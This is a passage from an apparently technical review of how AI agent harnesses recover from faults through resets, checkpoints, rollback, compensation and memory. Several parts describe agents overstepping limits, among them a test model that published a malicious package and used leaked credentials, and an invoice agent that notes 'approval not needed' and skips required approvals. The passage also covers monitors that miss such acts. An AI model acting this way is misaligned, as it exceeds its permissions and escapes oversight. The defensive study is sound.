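To check the calculation, Shen and colleagues restarted the agent 240 times from the restart points of 30 failed runs. The new runs succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 per cent for continuing. The restart point came at step 7 on average, far earlier than most monitors raise an alarm.

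These gains show what an ideal trigger could achieve. The calculation assumes that a harness using measured values never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, and no company will run hundreds of continuations to measure those values when deciding whether to restart one agent. The failed runs also came from only 21 of the 150 tasks, those the agent solved between two and six times out of eight. It solved 77 other tasks every time and 28 never, and restarting would help little with either group. This helps explain why Srinivasan and colleagues, who restarted runs using a monitor no better than chance, found that continuing was nearly always better.

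### When the failed attempt stays in the context

An agent that fails and tries again in the same conversation inherits its whole failed attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the harm this could do. A task has $T$ steps, all of which must succeed. On the first attempt each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$, so the attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$. Every later attempt has the record of a failure in its context, which raises the error rate to $\varepsilon_1$ and lowers the chance of success to $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$. The probability of succeeding within $K$ attempts is then

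$$p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

The first term is the probability that the first attempt succeeds. The second is the probability that the first attempt fails and at least one of the remaining $K-1$ succeeds. If the harness cleared the context before each retry, every attempt would succeed with probability $p_0$, and the total would be $1-(1-p_0)^K$.

Yang applies the formula to figures that Verdent, a maker of coding agents, published for SWE-bench Verified. Verdent's agent solved 76.1 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. With $p_0 = 0.761$, $p_1 = 0.113$ and $K = 3$, the formula also gives 81.2 per cent, whereas three clean and independent attempts would give 98.6 per cent. If each task has eight steps, the failed attempt would have raised the error rate per step from 3.4 to 23.9 per cent.

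The match is not evidence for the model, because Yang chose the free parameter $p_1$ to reproduce the 81.2 per cent.

Differences in task difficulty would explain the same figures without any contamination. Suppose the agent starts every attempt with a clean context, can never solve 18.8 per cent of the tasks, and has a 93.7 per cent chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. It would also solve 76.1 per cent at the first attempt and 81.2 per cent within three. Yang's paper contains two cases of this kind. USEagent, another coding agent, started afresh each time and solved 33.2 per cent of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5 per cent in five, where independent attempts would have given 86.7 per cent. OpenHands solved 44.1 per cent in five attempts, compared with a predicted 79.0 per cent. Both gaps are about twice as large as Verdent's, and Yang attributes them to shared task difficulty.

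The formula is still useful for calculating how much harm contamination would do if somebody measured $p_1$ directly, by retrying the same tasks with and without the failed attempt in the context. Yang's advice to clear the context before every retry needs more caution, because it follows from the assumption that a failed attempt can only do harm. The model has no term for anything useful the agent learned.

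### Rewinding the files and the context together

The tests of AgentRewind measured both the harm and the usefulness of a failed attempt. Zhuang and colleagues wrote MettleBench for these tests, a set of 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent could not see in full. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements in order and described the first one the work did not meet. A run ended when the work passed or when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

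The researchers compared three ways to continue after a rejection. They ran GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on MettleBench, and only GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| After a rejection | What the agent starts from | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Its current files and context | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
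| Restart | The original files, an empty context and a record of the failed checks | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Rewind | Files and context from a checkpoint it chooses, with a note on the failed attempt | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

Restarting did better than continuing on MettleBench but worse on Terminal-Bench, so discarding everything is not a safe default. Rewinding came first in all three columns, though its lead on Terminal-Bench was only 4.4 points.

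In one assignment, continuing and restarting both failed where rewinding succeeded. The agent had to repair Astropy, an astronomy library, and build a catalogue of image files without altering six that were deliberately malformed. The agent that continued ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and it could not recreate their exact contents. The restarting agent got the files back on each of its 26 restarts but lost its repairs every time, and it never met all ten requirements at once. The rewinding agent chose the same wrong setting, then returned to the checkpoint just before that choice, where its repairs and the six files were intact. A note warned it about the setting, and it went on to meet all ten requirements.

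Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the rewind at a time. Rewinding the context but not the files reduced GPT-5.4's success rate on MettleBench from 87.8 to 43.9 per cent. Rewinding both but giving the agent no note reduced it to 51.2 per cent. Both results are worse than the 62.2 per cent for never rewinding. An agent with an old context and new files is probably confused by changes it has no record of making. An agent without a note is likely to make the same choice again, especially here, because the researchers had set the model to always pick its most probable output. An agent with more randomness might depend less on the note.

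The optional edit overlay in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* avoids written summaries because they could pass on faulty reasoning. In AgentRewind, the agent's own note about its failure added more than 36 points, but the agent wrote it after a reliable program had identified the requirement it failed. The invoice agent gets no such message when it skips an approval, and its summary would probably describe the work as going well.

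Two features of the experiment favour rewinding. Many of the tasks involve operations that the agent's tools cannot undo, and the researchers did not limit steps or tokens, so the methods were not compared at equal usage. A fairer test of recovery began with 50 runs in which the agent had continued without rewinding and failed. Starting from identical copies of the files and context, agents that could rewind completed 30 per cent of the tasks, compared with 8 per cent for agents that could only continue.

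### Clearing the workspace and keeping the conversation

A harness can also wipe the working state and keep the context, the reverse of a plain reset. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this on data analysis in *LongDS-Bench*. Their benchmark has 68 tasks, averaging 33 questions each, built from notebooks on the data-science site Kaggle. Later answers depend on tables and definitions from earlier ones, which the agent keeps as variables in a running program.

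In the reset experiment, GPT-5.4 worked through 63 of the tasks. The researchers cleared all the variables once, at question 2, 4, 6 or 15, but left the conversation in place so that the agent could rebuild what it needed. They compared its later answers with those from a run without the reset. The reset helped slightly where the uninterrupted agent had got no more than 70 per cent of those later questions right, and did substantial harm where it had got more.

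This pattern plausibly arises because clearing the variables forces the agent to recompute earlier results, which helps if they were wrong but otherwise discards good ones. The most common long-range error on the benchmark was a cascade, in which the agent's current step was correct but used a wrong result from earlier.

Part of the pattern may be chance, though. The researchers grouped tasks by the score of the uninterrupted run, then compared the reset run with that same score. If the agent did unusually well on a task by chance, it would tend to score lower on any second run, with or without a reset, and if it did unusually badly, it would tend to score higher. Comparing two uninterrupted runs in the same way would show how much of the pattern is due to chance. The small gains on low-scoring tasks are the most doubtful, since chance alone could produce them.

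### Handoff files in practice

Anthropic's engineers have published their experience with resets on long coding projects. In their early design, a first agent turned a short request into files that every later session could read. According to the conference site AI Engineer (2026), these were a list of features marked by whether each passes its tests, a progress file, a Git repository and a start-up script. A new session can easily check much of this by running the tests again or reading the code's history, but it would have to take a sentence such as "the login page is finished" on trust.

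The engineers added resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it believed its context was nearly full. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety" and reports that starting a fresh context with a handoff fixed it, while compaction did not, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The behaviour had largely gone with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the old resets as "dead weight" on that model. The engineers dropped them and ran one session throughout, compacting the context as it filled.

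These are engineers' accounts of their own products, without controlled comparisons, and they are more about unfinished work than broken rules. They do show that a reset schedule tuned to one model can be useless for the next, so a developer who changes the model should test whether the resets still help.

The same engineers told the planning agent to describe what the product should do and leave out detailed technical choices. Every later session inherits the plan, and they worried that an error in those details would spread through everything built on it. Their concern fits the 56 failed runs in which Claude judged that a restored agent would repeat the fault. A progress file can spread errors in the same way as a plan.

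Anthropic's newer system makes the choice of what to keep less final because it stores every event of a session in a log outside the context. The harness can add to this log but not rewrite it. A new run can start with a short context and look up old events when it needs them, including those just before a particular action. If the invoice agent were returned to step 50, it could find its three payment orders in such a log, but the harness would have to make it check the log before paying anyone.

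## Actions in outside systems that rollback cannot reverse

An event log could remind the invoice agent of its three payment orders, but it would not bring the money back.

### The output commit problem

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, in systems of several computers that exchange messages. Such a system can recover from a crash by restarting from its latest saved checkpoint, but restarting cannot recall a message that has already left the system. Suppose a cash machine pays out £100, and the computer behind it then crashes and returns to a checkpoint from before the withdrawal. The customer still has the cash, but the computer has no record of the withdrawal. Elnozahy and colleagues covered this "output commit" problem in a 2002 survey of recovery methods, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the failures of agents' checkpoints as a case of it.

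The usual solution is to delay each outgoing message until the system has saved enough to recover the state that produced it. If the message is a payment, for example, the restored computer has a record of it after a crash.

Saving a record just after a payment works for crash recovery because a program that crashes was usually doing the right thing. But a harness often rolls an agent back because the action itself was wrong, so it deliberately returns to a point before the payment and discards the record. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes two options for an action such as a payment. The system can delay it, or let it go through and compensate later, which restores only a roughly equivalent state.

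### Sagas and three kinds of action

The theory of compensation comes from databases. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem looked at transactions so long that they would lock other users out of the data for hours. They proposed splitting each one into shorter steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ that take effect immediately, and pairing each step with a compensating step $C_i$. If step $j+1$ fails, the system runs

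$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A company might reserve money in its budget, order goods and then fail to book a courier. It should cancel the order before it releases the money, or it could be left with goods it can't pay for. Until the company cancels the order, other people can see it and act on it, and a saga can't prevent that.

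*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults in business software, sorts actions by how reversible they are.

| Kind | Example | What remains after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent renames a user account, and an administrator restores the old name | An entry in the service's log |
| Compensable | The agent pays an invoice twice, and the supplier refunds one payment | Two payments, a refund and perhaps a bank fee |
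| Irreversible | The agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor | The competitor's knowledge of the prices |

An action can move down this table as time passes. While a payment order waits in the bank's queue, the company can cancel it. Once the supplier has the money, the company needs a refund, which it may not get if the supplier goes bankrupt. How soon someone notices a deviation therefore affects whether its consequences can be reversed.

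### A package that 15 systems installed

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It published three versions of a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

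PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

Deleting the package, the exact opposite of uploading it, prevented further downloads but had no effect on the machines that had already run the code. Restoring the agent's test machine would have achieved even less. The security company could compensate for the access by replacing its credentials, but nobody could undo it. Anthropic found the incident only in a later review of 141,006 test runs.

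### Paying twice after a restore

Rollback can also cause new harm, such as the repeated payment orders in the invoice example. Many payment services guard against repeats with a request identifier. If two requests carry the same identifier, the service carries out only the first and returns the same result for both. This protects a program that resends a saved request. But a restored agent writes the request again, and if the identifier or wording differs, the service treats it as a new order.

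Zheng and colleagues tested this in Claude Code, running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that checked reference numbers. The checkpoint came just before a transfer. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

The researchers blame the randomness of language models, which persists even at settings meant to remove it. Randomness in the wording may matter less here than they suggest. The agent created a new random reference for each attempt, and an ordinary program that did so after the checkpoint would also pay twice. The agent paid twice because the reference was part of the state that the restore discarded, which is easier to fix than a model's choice of words.

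Rollback can also let an agent reuse a one-time approval. A context restored to the moment after a manager's approval still contains the approval, but no record that the agent used it. In the same experiments, a service that only checked whether an approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Zheng and colleagues also collected complaints about 12 agent frameworks. LangGraph users reported tools that ran again when a task resumed, CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. None of the 12 frameworks guaranteed that a tool would act exactly once.

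An agent can lose track of its actions even without a restore. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs to operate simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. Sometimes a program failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent rewrote it and carried on. The recovery did harm in 30 of 143 such cases, or an estimated rate of about one in four after weighting the sample. Twenty recoveries repeated an action, four deleted things the user already had, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product.

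Only 9 of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents, though the mix of harms is more useful. Across the whole sample, a rule that looked for repeated calls found 75 per cent of the duplications but only 41 per cent of the harmful recoveries. The damage remained at the end of the run in 49 of 51 cases.

### Five ways for a restored run to go wrong

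In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs and looked for five types of failure.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits some of the agent's own state | The agent's record says a file passed its checks, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
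| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The record says the tests passed, but the code dates from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | A restored mailing list includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
| The agent's second attempt turns out differently | A new random sample of tests misses a fault that the first sample found | 67.7% |
| An outside action survives but the record of it doesn't | The agent creates a second login credential, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it | 2.3% |

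The two large figures overstate the danger because they include any difference that could have changed the task's outcome, harmful or not. The 2.3 per cent figure probably understates the danger for an agent that pays invoices. Most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so few had lasting effects elsewhere.

E2B, whose checkpoints cover the most, had no failures of the first two types but still had failures of the other three, including a lost record of an outside action. A larger checkpoint makes the agent's own state more consistent, but it doesn't include the state of outside systems, such as a bank.

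The researchers also tested whether changing the order of acting and recording could help. They built 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed online resources, and interrupted each one between taking the action and saving a record of it. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, because the restored agent had no record of the action and could repeat it. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the restored agent had a record of an action that hadn't happened. A crash can always occur between the two steps, whichever comes first.

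### Checkpoints in everyday use

Checkpoints can be narrow in practice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves the state of the user's code before each prompt that starts a turn, tracking the files that Claude changes with its file-editing tools. It keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

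A rewind doesn't restore files that only shell commands changed. It also misses most edits by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), unless the main agent had already edited the same file. Checkpoints normally exclude the user's own edits and edits from other sessions running at the same time. An agent that works for 200 steps on a single prompt has only one checkpoint, from before it started, so a user can't rewind it to step 50.

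*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public evidence of how well recovery works in real use across 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 other programs for running agents over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. It found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in real work, at most one for each mechanism in each system. Of these reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 describe a partial recovery, 45 describe a failure, and 10 are unclear.

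Mechanisms that restore an earlier state had the worst recovery record. Rollback fully recovered the run in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. In one case, the undo command of Aider, a coding agent, removed the user's own uncommitted work along with a bad edit. Logs led to full recovery in seven of 25 reports and failed in none, because people could read them and repair the damage themselves.

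These counts are not success rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is a GitHub issue, and people file issues when something breaks, so working rewinds mostly go unreported. Comparing mechanisms is a little safer because the same bias affects all of them, but people may still mention a log mainly when it helped them.

The finding about compensation depends much less on who complains. None of the 38 harnesses and other programs in use offered a way to compensate for an agent's actions in outside systems. Two could clean up their own incomplete writes, which is a much smaller job. Three of the 12 research prototypes had measured compensation in tests, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in real work. Research on persistent agents has also paid little attention to rollback of any kind. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435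 works they surveyed.

### Keeping a log that rollback does not touch

The simplest protection against paying twice is a record of actions outside the checkpoint. For the invoice agent, it could work as follows.

1. Before a payment, the harness writes the invoice number, the amount and the recipient to the log.
2. The harness sends the order to the bank.
3. When the bank answers, the harness adds the answer to the log.
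4. After a rollback, the harness compares each new order with the log. If the bank has already made the payment, the harness gives the agent the saved answer and sends nothing.
5. If an entry has no answer, the harness asks the bank what happened or waits for a person to decide.

Step 4 requires the harness to recognise the same payment when it is worded differently. ACRFence, which Zheng and colleagues propose, would use a language model for this. The model would ignore changes in a reference number or a time but flag a new amount or recipient, and the system would then block the order until someone confirmed that it was a deliberate new action. The researchers have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model could misclassify a request. In the invoice case, simply comparing invoice numbers would probably be safer.

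Step 5 deals with the gap that Wu and colleagues found, which is that the log alone can't show whether an unanswered order went through. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across several machines, tested this with a task of six actions. In each of 24 runs, the agent's process stopped after an outside service had completed the third action but before the agent could record it. All 24 runs eventually produced the correct output, but the service held 174 records instead of the expected 144. The extra 30 were repeated actions that could not have been found by checking the output. A log that paused at the unknown result prevented automatic repeats, but continuing without duplicates required a service that could recognise them.

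### Request identifiers that survive a restore

In their main test, Sah and colleagues gave agents 12 business tasks in which an outside service carried out an action but its confirmation got lost. Agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 53 per cent of trials. Attaching an identifier computed from the task and the contents of the call reduced this only to 45 per cent, because just three of the 12 services checked identifiers.

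The researchers then ran two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, with all 12 services checking for duplicates, and the duplicates disappeared. Among trials where the agent could do the task under normal conditions, the recovery rate rose from 33 to 97 per cent. The test involved lost confirmations, not rollbacks, so the agent still had its history and had less reason to rewrite the call.

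Who creates the identifier also matters. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked a small model to create identifiers for its own operations. Harm occurred in six cases without identifiers and still occurred in five when the system enforced them, because the model gave a new identifier to an operation it had already performed.

Identifiers computed from the contents of a call have a different fault, because they can match actions that the task requires. The researchers calculated that these identifiers would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But they would also have matched required actions in 30 cases, such as putting a product back in the cart after emptying it. Two identical rent payments may likewise both be correct. The invoice company could avoid both faults by having the harness build the identifier from the invoice number and,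 where needed, the instalment number.

No identifier would have stopped the orders at step 90, because the agent was paying those invoices for the first time. The fault was that the payments had not been approved.

### Holding an action until a check passes

Preventing a wrong first payment requires checking it before it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. The system changes files in a private copy of the workspace and holds messages, payments and other outgoing actions in an outbox. When the task is ready, it checks the combined result, including which earlier data influenced each action. It then either releases the outbox and applies the file changes to the real workspace, or discards both.

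While an order is in the outbox, it is part of the harness's own state. A rollback to step 50 can delete the orders from step 90 along with the context if the harness also restores the outbox.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that ended in a forbidden action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Adaptations of existing defences, such as filters on single tool calls, stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these workflows around violations that emerge only over several steps, the kind Cordon is designed to detect, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works than of how often it would succeed elsewhere. Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

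As with the 20-step hold on the invoice orders, holding an action also gives a monitor more time. If an order comes $G$ steps after the deviation begins and the harness holds it for $H$ steps, the monitor can stop it as long as

$$\text{detection delay} < G + H$$

For the invoice orders, any hold longer than 10 steps is enough. If the order is itself the first sign of trouble, $G$ is zero and the hold must cover the whole delay.

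The best length depends on what waiting costs. Let $v$ be the cost of delaying one order by one step, $q$ the share of orders that are bad, and $L$ the loss from a bad order that gets out. With $G = 0$, the expected cost per order is

$$vH + qL\,P(\text{delay} \ge H)$$

If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, and $qL$ is greater than $vm$, the cheapest hold is

$$H^* = m \ln\frac{qL}{vm}$$

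Suppose one order in 100 is bad, a bad order costs £1,000, and each step of waiting costs a penny. If the monitor takes an average of 14 steps to detect a bad order, orders need to be held for about 60 steps, or half an hour at 30 seconds per step, and 1.4 per cent of bad orders still go out before the monitor detects them. If the average delay is 28 steps, the hold grows to about 100 steps and that share doubles. The hold has to be several times the average delay because it must also cover detections that are slower than average.

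The calculation assumes that the monitor eventually detects every bad order. If it never detects one in six, a longer hold won't catch them. After the package incident, Anthropic tested which of its monitors would have detected it. Its new monitors that block actions in real time caught such behaviour reliably. A separate set that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the upload, because the reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. They would have approved the package even if the harness had held it for their review.

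Some actions can't be held until the end of a task because later steps depend on their results. An agent that books a flight, for example, needs the confirmation before it can choose a hotel. The harness can hold such actions only briefly, or it can ask a person to approve each one.

### Compensating for what has already left

Once an action has reached an outside system, the only remedy is to compensate for it. Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, does this by writing old database rows back on a rollback. Before each change, it checks whether it has a way to compensate for the request, and rejects the request if it doesn't. Otherwise, it saves the old rows and makes the change in one database transaction, so that a crash can't leave the change in place without the information needed to undo it.

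Rejecting requests that it cannot undo makes the system's promise of rollback credible, but limits what the agent can do. The prototype handles only database operations written in SQL, the standard database language. Someone would have to write separate rules for each bank or mail service, and no rule could undo sending a confidential email.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the same data between the agent's edit and the rollback. If a clerk corrected a supplier's address after the agent had edited that row, restoring the agent's saved copy could erase the correction. It is safer to compare the row with what the agent left there and, if it has changed since, ask a person before restoring it.

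Compensation requires knowing which actions took effect, and an agent that guesses may make things worse. In three of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. UndoBench has a category for faults that occur during compensation, but Sah and colleagues did not test it. They left compensation out of their comparison because the agents had no prepared list of opposite actions.

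For the invoice company, such a list would be short. The company could cancel a payment order that the bank hasn't processed and ask for a refund of one that it has. The refund depends on the supplier, so the company would do better to make payment the last step for each invoice, after every step that could fail.

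## Notes and memory that carry a deviation into the next run

The invoice company cannot change the bank's ledger, but it owns the agent's notes and can easily delete "approval not needed" from them. Someone must first know that the line exists and find whatever else the agent wrote because of it. If nobody does, and the harness performs a plain reset at step 100, the new run receives the notes along with the company's instructions, which require a manager's approval. The agent has no record of having written "approval not needed" itself, so the line can look like an exception that somebody granted after the company wrote the instructions. If the agent takes it as an instruction, it will skip approvals from its first invoice, whereas the old run followed the rule for 59 steps.

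A deviation can also survive in other things the agent left behind.

| What survives | Invented example | Effect on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Progress file | "Invoices 1 to 40 complete", although nobody approved the last ten | The agent does not go back to those ten |
| Memory entry | "Approval not needed" | The agent skips approvals, perhaps in other jobs too |
| Summary used as a handoff | An account of the work that omits the approval rule | The agent may not know that the rule exists |
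| Code comment | "Approval check removed because it slowed the batch" | The agent leaves the check out when it next edits the script |
| Changed setting | Approval switched off in the payment script | The script sends payments without approval |

The setting is the hardest to notice because it works whether or not the agent reads it.

### Claims that outlast the conversation

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's notes affect a fresh session. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim to an agent over five messages. The researchers then erased the conversation, the tool outputs and the cache, and asked three neutral questions in a new session, so only the notes could carry the claim across. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right. The agent saved this as a preference, and when the user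 later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it advised the client to catalogue every item.

Across 16 models and two agent programs, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent when it had not. The agents chose what to save, so part of the gap could exist because they saved claims they already found persuasive. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task. The latest models relied on the claim less often, but their rate was still more than twice as high when they had saved it (40.8 per cent) as when they had not (16.8 per cent).

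The agents also altered claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8 per cent of runs, they gave the claim more authority than the user did, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact. In 25.0 per cent, they left out where the claim came from. The note "Approval not needed" also lacks a source, since it doesn't show that the agent made the decision itself.

### What a fact-check can catch

A bad note may contain a false fact, a loosened rule or a harmful plan. Fact-checking works best on false facts. If the notes list invoices 30 to 40 as approved by the manager, a program can check this against the manager's own record. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an agent's stored memory in which a woman's plan to found an academy became the statement that she was actively building it. Comparing the entry with the original conversation would expose the change.

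A loosened rule can pass the same check. The bank's records would seem to confirm "approval not needed", because three payments went through without approval. Only a comparison with the company's rules would show the problem. If a summary omits the rule, there is no line to check. Salle and colleagues found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

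A harmful plan may contain no factual claim. "Enter ten invoices, then send their payments together" is a procedure, and it is harmful only because it leaves no point at which to ask the manager. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that notes can do harm even when they all come from harmless work. Agents built up notes on ordinary web tasks and then received harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the requests without notes and 51 per cent with them. When neutral instructions of the same length replaced the notes, the figure was 38 per cent, so the content of the notes caused most of the rise. The notes described how to get tasks done but seldom when to refuse. All five models in this comparison became less safe with notes.

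*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent, whose rate of carrying out harmful instructions rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent as its memory grew. Both experiments concern requests the agent should have refused rather than drift from its own task, but fact-checking would have found few errors in either case.

### How many resets a deviation survives

The earlier formulas for the best cap assume that a reset makes the agent as good as new, but the agent's notes may restore a deviation. If they do so with probability $s$ after each reset, independently of the other resets, the deviation survives $n$ resets in a row with probability $s^n$ and lasts for $1/(1-s)$ resets on average, including the one that clears it.

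| $s$ | Survive five resets | Survive ten resets | Average resets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 20 |

Survival also reduces the value of a cap. Let $F$ be the probability that a run that starts clean deviates before the cap, and let $\pi$ be the share of runs that start out already deviating. A run starts that way if the previous one ended in a deviation and the notes restored it, so in the long run

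$$\pi = s\,[\pi + (1-\pi)F], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi = \frac{sF}{1-s+sF}$$

With the 157-step cap from the earlier example, $F$ is 0.27. At $s = 0.8$, about 52 per cent of runs start out deviating, and the loss rises from 0.27 to 0.71 per step. Resetting more often barely helps, since even the best cap, now about 82 steps, gives a loss of 0.67. If the company kept the 157-step cap and cleaned the notes enough to halve $s$ to 0.4, the loss would fall to 0.40. Unless cleaning the notes is very expensive, it is a much better choice here than shortening the cap.

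Deviations carried by real notes may last longer than $s^n$ implies, because a line stays in a file even if one run ignores it. If nobody deletes the line and each run acts on it with probability 0.8, about 80 per cent of all later runs will deviate, however many resets there are. Deviations also differ in how likely they are to survive. If four in five leave a note that every later run obeys and the fifth leaves nothing, $s$ is 0.8 at the first reset, but 80 per cent of the deviations survive five resets, rather than the 33 per cent that $s^n$ gives.

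Nobody has measured $s$ for broken rules. Mao and colleagues found 40.8 per cent for the latest models, which suggests that 0.8 may be too high for them, but the comparison is weak because a user's odd opinion about clutter is not much like an agent's own note about a payment rule.

### Imperfect repair

Maintenance engineers call a repair that doesn't fully restore a machine an imperfect repair. Brown and Proschan (1983), in *Imperfect repair*, modelled a device that is repaired whenever it fails. With probability $p$, the repair makes it as good as new. Otherwise the device works again, but is only as good as a working device of the age at which it failed. For an agent, $p$ corresponds to $1-s$, but the agent's case is worse because an agent that obeys a bad note is still deviating after the reset, whereas the device at least works after an imperfect repair.

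*G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) describes a more general model, in which a device's effective age after a repair is $q$ times its total running time. At $q = 0$ the device is as good as new, and at $q = 1$ it is as old as it was before the repair. Above 1, the repair has damaged the device. A reset does similar damage when it replaces a run that followed the approval rule for 59 steps with one that never follows it.

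If an agent's hazard rises with its effective age, it matters whether each reset also cleans up after earlier runs. Suppose each run lasts 67 steps and each reset removes half the wear from the latest run only ($q = 0.5$). The effective age is then about 34 steps after the first reset and 335 after the tenth. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) reviews another model, proposed by the statistician Kijima, in which each repair also reduces the wear that earlier repairs left behind. With the same factor of one half, the effective age after a reset never exceeds 67 steps. A harness that checks only the latest run's notes resembles the first model, and one that checks the whole file at every reset resembles the second.

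The 2007 review also points out that estimating $p$ in effect requires a record of which repairs were perfect. To estimate $s$, a developer would likewise have to check after every reset whether the deviation had come back.

### The same work with and without a memory

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent becomes less safe as its memory fills with ordinary work, without any attacker. They first ran agents with and without memory on the same 1,867 emails from one employee's mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Cumulative violations rose for both, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the collapse approached. The researchers therefore warn against treating a rising total as evidence that memory causes harm.

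Their main experiment removed that problem by keeping the test requests fixed. They fed an agent the first 200 messages of a stream, saved a copy of its memory, and gave it 40 test requests that it could not write back to memory. They repeated this every 200 messages and compared each answer with that of the same model without memory. An answer counted as a violation only if it was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory. Two of the streams were artificial, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each.

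On these two streams, designs that searched the whole history reached violation rates of about 30 to 50 per cent, while one that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. In one case, a summary combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. Shuffling the messages left most of the upward trends in place, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

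The rates are too high to apply to normal use, because the researchers chose requests that had caused a violation in a pilot and the model that judged the answers was too strict. Human annotators confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations it reported in a sample. The judge's errors might also create a trend, although the researchers argue that they raise the whole curve equally. The judge wrongly flagged 17 per cent of safe answers with memory and only 5 per cent of those without. If the presence of memory makes the judge less accurate, a larger memory might make it less accurate still.

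In a second test, the researchers planted unique passwords in the agent's files and searched its output for them, instead of relying on the judge. An agent wrote itself a workflow note, such as how to check that a service was running, and followed it in a later session, sometimes exposing a password. When the researchers added 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes, exposure became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and agent program. With GPT-5.4 it reached 10 per cent on one program and 30 per cent on the other, equivalent to two and six of the 20 tasks. No agent remarked that its note was unsafe. This is the closest evidence here to the invoice case, because the agent caused harm by following a procedure it had written for itself, and the other notes made it more likely to do so.

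### Taking over another agent's history

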